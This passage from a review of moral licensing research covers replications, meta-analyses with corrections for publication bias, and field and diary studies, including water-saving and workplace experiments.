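Each student worked with a second student, who tested the survey and checked the analysis. They asked the original researchers for any materials that were not public, and registered the methods and sample sizes in advance. Each replication had 2.5 times as many participants as the original, following a rule that Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015. If the true effect is zero, a replication of that size has about an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than one the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting.

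The team left one study out of the totals because the meaning of its materials had changed over the years. They counted two findings when a study had predicted different results under two conditions, which brought the total to 25.

| Result | Share of findings in the original studies | Share in the replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Positive consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

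If none of the 25 effects were real, chance would still produce about one significant result, equally likely to point in either direction. So the two licensing results, one of them marginal, are hardly more than we would expect if licensing didn't exist. Even allowing for the small sample of studies, it would be surprising if more than about a quarter of the eligible studies showed licensing when repeated in this way.

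The only clear success was the replication of a study by Berger and colleagues (2020), which resembles the case of the volunteer with undeclared income. In the original study, people who had earned money through an online platform with a social purpose reported less of it as taxable income. The marginal result came from repeating an experiment by Greene and Low (2014), which had found that people were more dishonest after recalling a time when they helped someone.

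The five consistency results are unlikely to be due to chance, which should produce fewer than one. Three concerned charitable giving and two concerned the environment. At most three of the five could be reversals of licensing effects, because the other two came from Rotella and Barclay's paper, which had already failed to find licensing. The audit drew only on studies designed to produce licensing, so it provides little evidence about the foot-in-the-door effect and shouldn't count as support for the large effects that Freedman and Fraser reported.

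Some of the 18 findings that showed neither may be small licensing effects that the replications missed. If an original study had 84 participants, the median in Ferguson and colleagues' collection, its replication would have 210. That gives roughly a 58 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 but only a 19 percent chance of detecting one of 0.15. Around ten of the roughly 18 original licensing effects should therefore have reappeared if they were all about 0.3, but only three or four if they were all about 0.15. The audit is strong evidence against effects of the size that the early literature reported, but weaker evidence against effects as small as the one in *Many Labs 3*.

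The direction of the results is weak evidence for licensing. Donnelly and colleagues found that 64 percent of the replications found an effect in the same direction as the original, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. With only 25 findings, that difference could easily be luck. In 80 percent of cases, the replication found a smaller effect than the original.

The audit also helps explain why the literature looked so convincing. The team calculated how much power the original studies had to detect the effects they reported, and the median was 58.6 percent. A study has about that much power when its p-value is close to .03, so the typical result had only just reached significance. If the smaller effects in the replications are closer to the truth, the median power was only 11.1 percent, and about one in nine studies should have reached significance. Yet nearly three-quarters of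 the original findings showed licensing. Selective publication and flexible analysis could both produce this gap.

Some psychologists would object that a random sample gives a careless study as much weight as a careful one. Donnelly and colleagues reply that quality is partly a matter of opinion, and that readers can still look up the studies they find most compelling. This reply seems right but incomplete. An audit estimates how often published findings hold up. That is a separate question from whether licensing ever occurs, which a single reliable demonstration would be enough to show.

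The variety of the studies makes a single verdict even harder. In one, researchers asked Christians to pray before deciding about a donation. In another, researchers told people that lottery money came from either a state agency or a casino. Someone who believes in licensing could reasonably doubt that every task should produce it. But the researchers who designed the tasks expected it, and most reported finding it.

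### Were the replications fair tests?

Defenders of licensing have offered several reasons why a real effect might fail to reappear. One is that the materials now mean something different to participants. The *Reply to PCIRR Stage 2 decision letter #726*, from the team that repeated the job-applicant experiment, discusses a reviewer's suggestion of this kind. Students who chose the Black or female applicant in 2001 may have felt they were doing so despite the applicant's race or sex, which would seem praiseworthy, while participants today may feel they are choosing the applicant because of it. Since many Americans object to that kind of preference, the choice may have made participants want to stress that they treat everyone equally, which would explain the reversed result for gender. The reviewer pointed out that participants in the replication chose the Black or female star applicant more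 often than the white male one, which fits this account.

This explanation is plausible for that experiment, but it can't account for much else. *Many Labs 3* collected its data in 2014 and still found an effect with statements from 2001. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues published their failed replications only five years after the original study, and the meanings of words like "generous" and "fair" can hardly have changed much in that time. There is also no obvious reason why remembering a time you helped someone should mean something different now.

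Giurge and colleagues also tested whether licensing failed to appear because Democrats, after the MeToo movement, weren't tempted to say that a job suits a man. If that were the reason, participants with more sexist attitudes should still have shown licensing, and they didn't. It also seems unlikely that people felt free to favor men without a license, because fewer than 26 percent of the control group favored men in either experiment.

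Moving the experiments online may weaken licensing, but it isn't the only reason the effects have shrunk. Most of the failed replications took place online, and *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* attributes many of them to the lack of an audience. But the first two attempts with the story-writing task, both small, took place in a laboratory and also found no effect. *Many Labs 3* tested most of its participants at universities and found an effect much smaller than the original.

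The remaining defense is that the first task failed to make people feel they had done anything good. In the three replications of the story-writing experiment, between 44 and 56 percent of participants ignored the instructions, which is direct evidence of a problem with the task. These participants wrote about somebody else or used the words to deny having the quality, as in "I am neither a very caring nor compassionate individual."

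Participants who did write about their own good qualities showed no licensing either. This comparison is imperfect because people who follow instructions may differ from people who don't, and selecting them afterward undoes some of the random assignment. It also isn't clear that the original participants followed the instructions any better. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues used the more explicit wording from one of the original experiments, whereas the original donation study with a neutral group never explicitly told people to use the words in a story about themselves. In the online replication, the negative words did raise donations, so the task could affect people.

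Giurge and colleagues think the most plausible explanation of their results is that the first task didn't work. After Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, Democrats may have felt that voting for a woman proved very little about their views. But the researchers acknowledge that earlier studies had reported licensing after acts that seem even more trivial, such as saying one intends to give blood. If researchers can accept a trivial act as a license when the effect appears and reject a more serious one when it doesn't, no experiment could count against the theory.

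To avoid this, researchers have to measure what people think of the first act. Xiao and colleagues added questions about this after a reviewer, Ethan Meyers, objected to a gap in the original experiment. It had never tested the credentials theory's central claim that a good record changes how people interpret a doubtful act. Participants regarded choosing the outstanding Black applicant as moral, and they thought that showing no preference between hiring men and women was the least prejudiced answer. This suggests that people understood the materials much as Monin and Miller had intended. However, the team notes that participants may have thought about the morality of their choice only because the researchers asked about it.

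Donnelly and colleagues recommend establishing one reliable demonstration of licensing before extending the idea to new areas. The story-writing task now looks like a poor candidate. The task with sexist statements is a better one, and the first improvement would be to restore the group that sees no statements. Detecting an effect of 0.15 would require roughly 700 people in each group, more than three times as many as in Monin and Miller's whole experiment.

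## Meta-analyses and the correction for unpublished results

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the larger ones, and can also compare experiments that differ in design. With thousands of participants, the average can look very precise, but it is unreliable if the selection of studies is biased. Suppose that licensing didn't exist, that every experiment had 42 people per group, and that journals published only significant licensing results. The published experiments would then show an average effect of about 0.5, and adding more of them would make the estimate look more certain without bringing it closer to zero.

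### How the estimate shrank

Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average licensing effect of 0.31. They also tested which features of the studies predicted a larger effect, and only publication status did. Whether participants thought about their good deeds or their good traits made no reliable difference, nor did whether the target behavior was real or hypothetical.

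Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing: a culture-moderated meta-analysis*, found almost the same average, 0.32, from 106 effects. They took 34 of those effects from Blanken and colleagues' report, and the two collections of published studies overlapped heavily, so the two averages are not independent.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch thought their result was safe from publication bias because it would take 4,531 additional studies with no effect to make the average nonsignificant. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, point out that this number, called the fail-safe N, assumes the missing studies would average exactly zero. If licensing doesn't exist and journals select the studies that found it by chance, the unpublished studies should average slightly below zero, so fewer of them would be enough to make the average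 nonsignificant. The fail-safe N also concerns only whether an effect is significant, not how large it is.

Kuper and Bott then compared the two datasets and found several errors. Blanken and colleagues had entered one consistency result, from Young and colleagues' study of recalled good deeds, as a licensing result. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had made a bigger mistake with the experiment on green shopping and cheating. The original paper had labeled its standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so with about 40 people per group it is roughly six times smaller. Dividing by the standard error turned an effect of about 0.5 into one of more than 3, which would mean the two groups hardly overlapped. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had also entered the experiment twice.

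After correcting the errors, Kuper and Bott removed studies that didn't measure licensing in the usual sense, such as those in which people relied on someone else's good deeds. They also averaged results that came from the same participants. This left 76 effects, which averaged 0.27 before any correction for publication bias.

The cleaner data also weakened a claim about culture. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had found licensing in North America and Western Europe but consistency in Southeast Asia. All five of their Southeast Asian effects came from a single sample of 111 people in Thailand. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* also reports consistency across seven Asian effects. However, it reports an average of −0.45 in the United Kingdom and 0.15 in the rest of Europe, a difference that culture seems unlikely to explain. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from these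 regional figures, because each region has few studies and they often come from the same laboratories.

### Two corrections for missing studies

Kuper and Bott used two methods to estimate what the average would be without publication bias. One gave −0.05 and the other 0.18.

The lower figure comes from a regression method called PET-PEESE. Like the funnel plot, it relies on publication bias exaggerating the effects of small studies more than those of large ones. Kuper and Bott fitted a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to push the result from the truth. According to this line, an experiment should find an effect of about 0.25 with 42 people per group and about 0.02 with 700 per group. An experiment so large that chance played no part should find −0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

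The higher figure comes from a three-parameter selection model, which uses p-values. It jointly estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how much less likely nonsignificant results are to be published than significant ones. If nonsignificant results were a quarter as likely to be published, for example, each one in the collection would stand for four that researchers had obtained. The model adjusts the average to allow for the missing results, which gave an interval from 0.06 to 0.29. The evidence of publication bias was significant with the regression method (p = .008) but not quite significant with the selection model (p = .065).

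Chance may explain some of the disagreement, since both intervals include every effect between 0.06 and 0.16. It is a less convincing explanation for the North American studies, where the regression method gave −0.13 and the selection model gave 0.31. For the European studies, the two methods gave almost the same estimates, 0.10 and 0.11.

The methods also have different weaknesses. The regression method treats any link between small samples and large effects as a sign of bias, but the same link would appear if researchers recruited fewer people for tasks they knew had strong effects. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened, because nobody has been able to predict when licensing will be strong. Several of the large studies also repeated earlier small ones and found smaller effects with much the same task. However, the method can overcorrect if researchers have analyzed their data flexibly.

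The selection model assumes that a result's chance of publication changes sharply at p = .05. Some licensing researchers have counted results with p-values between .05 and .10 as support for their predictions, so the real cutoff may be less strict. When Kuper and Bott tried cutoffs between .10 and .30, the corrected effect fell to about 0.05 or lower. They ran this analysis only after seeing that the methods disagreed, so its results are only suggestive.

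The model is also less accurate for studies that measure several behaviors, as the green shopping experiment did with lying and stealing. A journal may accept such a study because of one striking result, but Kuper and Bott had to average that result with the others, which partly hides the selection. Their simulations showed that the model then corrects too little.

These problems suggest that 0.18 is too high, while −0.05 may be too low. An average of about 0.1 would be consistent with both methods. Detecting an effect of that size would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

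### Which studies should count

Ferguson and colleagues object that both early reviews included only experiments in which the researchers had predicted licensing, a problem that neither correction can fix. Suppose two teams run identical experiments, asking people to recall a good deed and then inviting them to donate to charity. If one team predicted licensing and the other predicted consistency, the reviews would include only the first team's results. This rule also excluded foot-in-the-door studies, which provide most of the evidence for consistency.

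Researchers haven't agreed on when licensing should occur, so their predictions are a poor basis for deciding which experiments to include in a review. Selecting experiments this way was likely to favor licensing even if journals had published every study. Limiting a review to conditions in which a theory predicts licensing would be reasonable if that theory were established.

Ferguson and colleagues instead looked for every experiment with the standard design, whatever its authors had predicted. They screened more than 22,000 titles and abstracts. For good first acts, they found 217 comparisons with 31,242 people, and the average effect was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. They point out that this average means little by itself because it mixes two kinds of research that usually find opposite results. Adding more foot-in-the-door studies would push the average toward consistency,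 whatever the other studies found.

They also analyzed 132 comparisons, involving 14,443 people, that began with a bad act. The table shows where they found effects. Positive numbers mean balancing and negative numbers mean consistency.

| First act | Target behavior | Comparisons | Average effect (95% interval) | Corrected by regression | Corrected by selection model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 67 | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | −0.04 | 0.00 |
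| Good | Good, in foot-in-the-door studies | 37 | −0.44 (−0.59 to −0.29) | No sign of bias | −0.47 |
| Good | Good, in other studies | 109 | 0.03 | n/a | n/a |
| Bad | Good | 113 | 0.27 (0.18 to 0.37) | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bad | Bad | 18 | −0.02 (−0.28 to 0.24) | n/a | n/a |

The article gives the interval for licensing as 0.16 to 0.44, but the upper limit is almost certainly a misprint. The interval should extend about equally far on either side of 0.25, and the article's regression results give an upper limit of 0.34. The other intervals match the results tables.

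Before correction, a good act made people more likely to do something bad, such as cheat, but not less likely to do something good, such as donate. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that licensing occurs reliably only with bad target behaviors. Even this conclusion is too strong, because both corrections reduce the effect to about zero. Ferguson and colleagues don't regard the corrected figures as the true effects, since both methods can overcorrect when studies are small and their results vary widely. That is a fair reason not to conclude that the effect is exactly zero. But the two methods agree here, unlike in Kuper and Bott's analysis, so 0.25 is probably much too high.

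The foot-in-the-door effect is more robust because it remains after correction, but it has received less scrutiny. Ferguson and colleagues found no unpublished foot-in-the-door studies and knew of no large replications, and the median sample was only 74 people. Every study they included from before 2001 was a foot-in-the-door study. Researchers who found licensing in those years may not have published it because it contradicted everything in print.

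In other studies where both acts were good deeds, the average effect was close to zero, so the result also doesn't mean that one good deed generally leads to another. Foot-in-the-door studies are unusual in that both acts involve a request for help and the second request is larger. The meta-analysis can't separate these two features, so it's unclear which matters.

### Compensation after a bad act

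Some of the evidence for compensation comes from studies of guilt that predate the term "moral licensing". In an experiment by Carlsmith and Gross (1969), people who believed they had given someone painful electric shocks were more likely to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

Other evidence comes from "door-in-the-face" studies, in which a researcher asks for a large favor that most people refuse and then asks for a smaller one. Ferguson and colleagues count the refusal as a bad act because it is a failure to help. But people may agree to the smaller favor because the researcher seems to have compromised or the favor looks small by comparison. The evidence for compensation doesn't depend on these studies, since the average effect was nearly the same after people did something wrong (0.25) as after they failed to do something good (0.27).

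Publication bias is a more serious worry, because only five of the 132 comparisons were unpublished. The regression method removes the compensation effect, while the selection model leaves an effect of 0.12, with an interval that just reaches zero. Compensation therefore has only slightly better support than licensing.

The claim that people compensate only by doing good is also weakly supported. Just 18 comparisons measured a bad target behavior, and their interval includes a modest effect in either direction. Ferguson and colleagues compared good and bad target behaviors using two statistical models, and the difference was significant in only one.

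For the same reason, the lack of reliable negative consistency isn't strong evidence that one bad act never leads to another. It also doesn't contradict the experiments in which small lies grew, because those experiments lacked the control group this meta-analysis required.

### Which predictions failed

Ferguson and colleagues used the same data to test the theories. The moral credits theory did especially badly, because the results were the reverse of its predictions. According to the theory, 22 of the comparisons should have shown no licensing, since a clear wrong in the same domain would look hypocritical, but their average effect was 0.25. The 132 comparisons that should have shown licensing had an average effect of −0.03.

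This test depends on Ferguson and colleagues' crude assumption that every bad target behavior is a clear wrong and every failure to do good is ambiguous. The police chief question therefore counted as a clear wrong, although Monin and Miller had deliberately made it ambiguous. When Ferguson and colleagues reclassified the bad behaviors by whether participants could have had an innocent reason for them, only five comparisons involved a clear wrong in the same domain, too few to test the hypocrisy prediction. The other 148 comparisons still averaged only 0.02, so the theory's prediction of licensing failed under both classifications.

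The moral credentials theory did no better. It predicts licensing when the target behavior is ambiguous and in the same domain, but the 87 comparisons of this kind showed consistency (−0.16). After the reclassification there were 102, and their average was not significantly different from zero. These groups probably include many foot-in-the-door studies, which could be hiding some licensing in the rest. The result is evidence against the theory as a general rule, but it doesn't show that people never use a good record in the way the theory describes.

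Self-perception theory predicts more consistency after acts that take effort, but Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between performed and hypothetical acts once they accounted for foot-in-the-door studies, which always use performed acts. Before this adjustment, the theory seemed to do better, with consistency after performed acts (−0.16) and licensing after hypothetical ones (0.17). The measure of effort was also weak, because signing a petition counts as a performed act while a recalled deed might have taken months.

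The average was 0.04 for tasks that focused people on their behavior and −0.06 for tasks that focused them on their identity. Effron and Conway's theory predicts these directions, but the difference was far too small to be reliable.

The results for bad acts also fit the credits theory poorly. People did not compensate more after harming someone than after failing to help, and the theory doesn't explain why they would make up for a bad act by giving to charity but not by cheating less. Guilt remains a possible explanation, but Ferguson and colleagues couldn't test it separately because that would require measuring how guilty people felt.

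Another explanation, proposed by van de Ven and colleagues in 2018, is that people who are tempted to do something questionable may look for an excuse, and a past good deed can provide one. Cheating on a paid task offers a gain, while refusing to donate only avoids a loss, so people may have more reason to look for an excuse before cheating. Researchers could test this by varying how much participants stand to gain. If the corrections for unpublished results are right, though, the licensing effect may be very small.

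### Same domain or a different one

The meta-analyses give no good reason to think that licensing is weaker when the second act is in a different domain. Blanken and colleagues had expected it to be weaker, but the data did not support this. They reasoned that people often spend a refund for a delayed flight on the same trip, so they might also use moral credit in the domain where they earned it.

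In a simple comparison, Ferguson and colleagues found licensing across domains (0.17) but not within them (−0.06). That difference disappeared when they accounted for the target behavior and the foot-in-the-door studies. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, which left out foot-in-the-door studies, gives averages of 0.17 within domains and 0.23 across them, but this difference is not reliable.

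It would be surprising if licensing were this general, since an act usually reveals less about how a person will behave in other domains than in the same one. People may keep a single moral account that covers everything, as in the credits theory. But these averages are not corrected for publication bias. If licensing were close to zero everywhere and journals favored positive results, the published effects would also be similar within and across domains.

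### Does licensing need an audience?

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* tests the reputation theory's prediction that licensing depends on an audience. Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay, whose online replication found no licensing, wrote the paper with two colleagues.

The meta-analysis pooled 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Published effects averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02, a gap much like the one in the earlier reviews. Two coders rated whether anyone could see what participants did. Observation counted as explicit when, for example, participants gave their answers directly to the experimenter. In the middle category, other people were present, as in a classroom, but weren't watching directly. The coders could not rate 35 studies for lack of information.

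| Observation | Effects | Participants | Average effect | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Explicit | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues corrected for unpublished results without choosing between the regression method and the selection model. They fitted 36 models with different assumptions about publication bias and about whether there is any effect, and gave more weight to the models that fit the data better.

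It also produces a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. For explicit observation, the Bayes factor was 9.14, which is moderate evidence of licensing. For no observation, the article gives 0.11 in its abstract and results table but 0.36 in the text. The table also lists a 26 percent probability of an effect, starting from even odds. That implies a Bayes factor of about 0.35, so 0.36 may be the correct figure. Both figures favor no effect, but 0.11 is moderate evidence and 0.36 is weak. For all the studies together, the article gives both 1.37, which favors an effect, and 0.46, which favors no effect, so it is unclear whether licensing exists on average.

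The evidence for licensing under observation is weaker than the large effect suggests. The eleven effects come from 546 people, or about 25 per group, and in an experiment of that size an effect must be about 0.57 to reach significance. If there were no real effect and journals published only significant licensing results, the published average would be nearly 0.7, which is close to the observed average of 0.65.

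Rotella and colleagues reply that 11 effects are enough because the results were consistent, and that they found only weak signs of publication bias in this group. But selecting significant results from small studies would also make them look consistent, and 11 small studies provide little data for any correction. The corrected interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. When the team repeated the analysis with six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and one analysis slightly favored no effect.

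The comparison is also not randomized. Researchers who watched their participants may have differed in many ways from those who didn't, and their studies were smaller, with about 50 people per effect compared with nearly 220 in the unobserved studies. Explicit observation still predicted larger effects after Rotella and colleagues controlled for publication status and whether the study was online. They did not include sample size in that analysis, so some of the apparent effect of an audience could arise because small studies tend to exaggerate effects.

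Another difficulty is that a good reputation should help only with people who know about it, yet Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies in which the same audience seemed to see both acts and studies that used separate audiences. However, only 28 comparisons had separate audiences, and the analysis included foot-in-the-door studies.

Individual experiments also conflict. Kristofferson and colleagues (2014) found licensing only when both acts were public, while Greene and Low found it only when the second act was private.

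Observation is still a promising explanation, and it would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to do a good or neutral act, and randomly decide whether somebody watches them. If the licensing effect is about 0.5 with an audience and zero without one, an experiment with around 500 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. According to Rotella and colleagues, only one earlier study had tested reputation directly, and it was too small to be conclusive.

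## Field experiments and diary studies

Most of the experiments in the meta-analyses took place in one session, with participants who knew they were being studied. In a natural field experiment, researchers record ordinary behavior, such as taking a shower or doing a paid job, among people who don't know about the experiment. These people have no reason to guess the hypothesis or give answers that make them look good, and the measurements can continue for months.

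In a field experiment, researchers can randomly assign a campaign that encourages households to save water, but they can't make households save it. The campaign may also affect electricity use in ways that don't depend on saving water, for example by making people look more closely at all their bills. Such an effect wouldn't count as licensing, which has to come from the good act and how people interpret it.

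### Saving water and using electricity

Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013) report the best-known field evidence for licensing in *For better or for worse?* They gave some residents of an apartment complex weekly feedback on their water use. Those residents used 6.0 percent less water on average, but their electricity use rose by 5.6 percent compared with the control group.

Tiefenbeck and colleagues ruled out that residents used more electricity because they had saved money on water. They consider the result consistent with licensing but call for more research on the psychological process, since a rise in electricity use doesn't show that anyone felt entitled to it. The experiment was also small and short, with nine weekly electricity readings for each of 154 apartments.

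Jessoe, Lade and colleagues (2017), in *Spillovers from Behavioral Interventions*, studied the same two resources in nearly 50 times as many homes and found the opposite. They followed 7,341 single-family homes in Burbank, California, during a severe drought, and randomly chose 4,559 to receive a report every two months. The reports compared each home's water use with that of similar neighbors, gave tips on saving water and displayed a smiling or frowning face, but never mentioned electricity.

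Homes that received the reports used 2.9 percent less water and 1.3 to 2.2 percent less electricity over the summer. The 1.3 percent estimate, equivalent to switching off one 15-watt bulb, is more credible because it adjusts for these homes having used slightly less electricity before the reports began.

Some of this saving could be mechanical, since a household that does less laundry uses less water and runs the dryer less. Jessoe and colleagues simulated household appliances and estimated that such links explain only about a quarter of the saving. The timing also suggests another cause. Electricity use fell most between 3 and 7 p.m., while water use fell mainly in the early morning and at 7 p.m., probably because people watered their gardens less. The electricity saving was also larger on hotter days, as it would be if people used less air conditioning.

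This looks like positive consistency, but the electricity saving lasted only from June to August, while the water saving continued and was larger over the full year (4.4 percent). If the reports had led people to see themselves as conservers, we might expect both savings to continue, although households have less electricity to save once they no longer need air conditioning. People may instead have paid more attention to the first few reports. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, Jessoe and colleagues write more cautiously that the messages appear to cause a small reduction.

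*Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation* (Goette and Lim, 2025), the most informative test so far, avoids the problem of shared appliances by measuring shower water and air conditioning separately. It covered 2,210 occupied rooms in four residential colleges in Singapore. Some bathrooms received shower heads with a light that changed from green to red as a shower went on, and blinked red after 24 liters. Others had a poster ranking the bathroom's average water use against similar bathrooms. A third group had a poster ranking air-conditioning use, and the control group had a general poster about saving resources.

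The light reduced water use by 15.9 percent and the ranking poster reduced it by 3.5 percent. Neither affected air conditioning. The light's estimated effect on air-conditioning use was an increase of one minute a day, from an average of about three and a half hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 12 minutes less to 14 minutes more. The air-conditioning poster did not change air-conditioning or shower use.

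An increase of 14 minutes would be about 6.5 percent, so the interval just includes a rise of 5.6 percent. But the 5.6 percent rise that Tiefenbeck and colleagues found was in total electricity use. Goette and Lim think air conditioning was probably responsible for that rise. If so, air conditioning use must have risen by more than 5.6 percent. The students in Singapore also saved far more water, which should have earned them a larger license under the moral credits theory.

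However, the light may not have made them feel virtuous. Showers averaged about 29 liters even with the light, so a blinking red warning must have appeared at the end of many of them. The ranking poster provides a better test because it showed some residents that they were doing well. The poster increased water use in the highest-ranked bathrooms, by 1.2 liters per shower at the 90th percentile, and reduced it in the lowest-ranked, by 3.9 liters at the 10th percentile.

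Goette and Lim note that this pattern fits licensing but also conformity, since people who learn that others use more water may decide that they can too. Data on air conditioning can help separate the two explanations, because the shower poster gave no information about how much air conditioning other people used. Conformity should therefore have no effect there, while licensing across domains should lead the highest-ranked residents to use more. If anything, they used less, although this result was only marginally significant. Conformity thus seems the better explanation, unless saving water licenses people to use more water but not more air conditioning.

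Two other studies found that a campaign to save one resource also reduced the use of another. In *One thing leads to another*, Goetz, Mayr and Schubert (2024) evaluated a campaign that concerned only hot water. Energy use for room heating fell by 5.6 percent, and the reduction was still present a year after the campaign. Goette and Lim add that this campaign had no effect on electricity use. They also describe a 2021 study by Carlsson and colleagues in which a water-saving campaign reduced energy use only among households that already used water efficiently. Licensing would predict the reverse, because those households had the best record of saving water with which to justify using more energy.

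| Study | Change in water use | Change in another resource |
|---|---|---|
| Tiefenbeck and colleagues | −6.0% | Electricity: +5.6% |
| Jessoe and colleagues | −2.9% in summer | Electricity: −1.3 to −2.2% in summer, no change over the full year |
| Goetz and colleagues | Not stated in the abstract | Room heating: −5.6%; electricity: no change |
| Goette and Lim, light | −15.9% | Air conditioning: no change |
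| Goette and Lim, ranking poster | −3.5% | Air conditioning: no change |

Only the smallest study found a result that resembles licensing. The studies took place in different climates and used different messages, so the larger ones don't prove that this result was a fluke. But anyone planning a water-saving campaign has little reason to expect it to increase electricity use.

### Effects that resemble licensing

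When a good act seems to lead to a worse one, the cause may have nothing to do with morality. It may be saved money, for example. Reimers and colleagues imagine two sales representatives who each replace car journeys with an electric bike. The first calculates how much she is saving and spends it on foreign travel. The second feels that she has done something good for the environment and starts choosing the meat dish over the vegetable dish at work. Both cancel out some of the emissions they saved, but only the second shows licensing.

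Economists call this loss of expected savings a rebound effect. Efficient bulbs make lighting cheaper, for example, so people light more rooms for longer. This can happen without people thinking about their earlier behavior. Researchers can rule out this explanation by studying good acts that save no money, such as buying organic food that costs more than the usual kind. In Singapore, the students' rent covered water, so they saved no money by taking shorter showers.

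Another possibility is limited attention. A campaign that gets people to concentrate on one task may lead them to neglect another. Goette and Lim cite a 2023 study by Trachtman in which messages encouraging people to log their meals made them less likely to meditate, and messages about meditation made them less likely to log their meals. In a 2021 study by Medina, reminders about credit card payments led people to pay more in overdraft fees on their checking accounts. Paying a credit card bill is unlikely to make people feel morally licensed, but a researcher who saw only the two behaviors might mistake the effect for licensing.

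These two explanations make different predictions. If reminders do harm by taking up attention, they could do so even when people ignore the advice. Licensing should occur only if people believe they have done something good, and should be stronger among those who learn they have done well. A field experiment can therefore distinguish between the explanations by varying what people learn about their performance while keeping the number of messages the same.

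The two behaviors may also be physically connected. In a hot climate, showers and air conditioning both cool people down, so someone who takes a shorter shower may need more air conditioning. Goette and Lim looked for this too and found no effect on air conditioning, which counts against such a connection.

Stable traits create the opposite problem, because they make good acts cluster even if no act affects any other. Suppose that half of all people are conscientious. On any occasion, 60 percent of them recycle and 60 percent save electricity, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Among people who recycle, 50 percent will then save electricity, compared with 33 percent of those who don't. A survey would show apparent positive consistency, which could hide any licensing effect. Random assignment removes the problem in the water studies, but researchers need other solutions in diary studies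 and surveys.

### An employer's good deed

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni tested whether an employer's good deed can license workers to misbehave, whereas people in the water studies had saved the water themselves. They hired people online for a short transcription job and told some of them that the firm gave money to charity. According to Quartz's *employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*, workers received 10 percent of their pay in advance and could still collect payment for any item they marked as illegible, so they could take the advance and do nothing, or claim that readable items were unreadable.

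The 2017 working paper, with more than 3,000 workers, reports that the charitable giving led 20 percent more of them to shirk. The version List and Momeni published in 2021, with more than 1,500 workers, reports a 24 percent increase. Both increases are relative, so if 20 in every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, a 24 percent increase would raise that to about 25.

The workers' misconduct was real, and they didn't know about the experiment, but they hadn't done anything good. They hadn't chosen to donate or given anything up, so according to self-perception theory, the gift would teach them nothing about themselves. To gain moral credits, they would have to feel that the gift was partly theirs.

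The wording of the message suggests that this feeling may matter. The main results in Burbano and Chiles's (2018) working paper, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, were significant when the firm said it was donating on behalf of the workers, but not when it announced the same donation without those words. This fits licensing, though a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't establish a difference between them. Workers who read that a gift was made in their name might also resent it if they would have preferred higher pay.

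Burbano and Chiles found the opposite result in a field experiment. They hired online workers to make market research calls and report the outcomes. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could check which calls had taken place. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility misreported 0.65 fewer of their five calls on average, compared with 0.54 fewer for workers who signed an honor code. Neither treatment reduced false claims for bonuses.

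In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, Burbano and Chiles asked people how they would behave in a similar job. Learning that the employer was socially responsible made them feel worse about lying to it, at least if they believed that its good works were sincere. It didn't make them feel that they were doing good themselves, so the effect may come from a sense of obligation to a decent employer, which wouldn't necessarily extend to anyone else.

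One result in the phone experiment does concern workers' own good deeds. Those who said they volunteered for charities misreported more calls than the others. Burbano and Chiles consider this consistent with licensing, but note that the volunteering is self-reported. People who invent phone calls may also invent volunteering, in which case the correlation would not be evidence about the effect of good deeds.

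### Good and bad deeds through the day

Diary studies cover a much wider range of behavior because people report whatever they happen to do. In *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues sent phone alerts to 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each time, people reported whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour.

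People who had done a good deed earlier in the day were less likely to report doing another one later and more likely to report doing a bad one, as licensing predicts. People who had received a good deed were more likely to do one themselves, which the researchers called moral contagion.

Nobody assigned these good deeds at random, so other explanations are possible. Researchers can remove the influence of stable traits by comparing people with themselves at other times, but circumstances also change. Someone who helps a colleague in the morning may do less in the afternoon because the colleague no longer needs help. A day spent among other people offers more chances to be both kind and rude than a day spent alone. Someone who has just told the researchers about a good deed may also find it easier to admit to a bad one.

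Comparing people with their own averages also creates a statistical bias. Suppose someone answers 15 signals and reports three good deeds, one bad deed and nothing on the other 11 occasions, in random order. Good deeds make up 20 percent of their answers. But if we pick one of the good deeds and look at the other 14 answers, only two (14 percent) are good deeds. The share of bad deeds rises slightly, from 6.7 to 7.1 percent. The person seems to do fewer good deeds and more bad ones after a good deed, although the order is random. Analyses need to correct for this small bias because the effects researchers are looking for are also small.

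A diary study could support a stronger conclusion if researchers randomly asked some people to do a good deed on some mornings and then recorded the rest of their day as usual. This would combine random assignment with ordinary behavior and test licensing over hours instead of minutes.

### What people intend, do and believe

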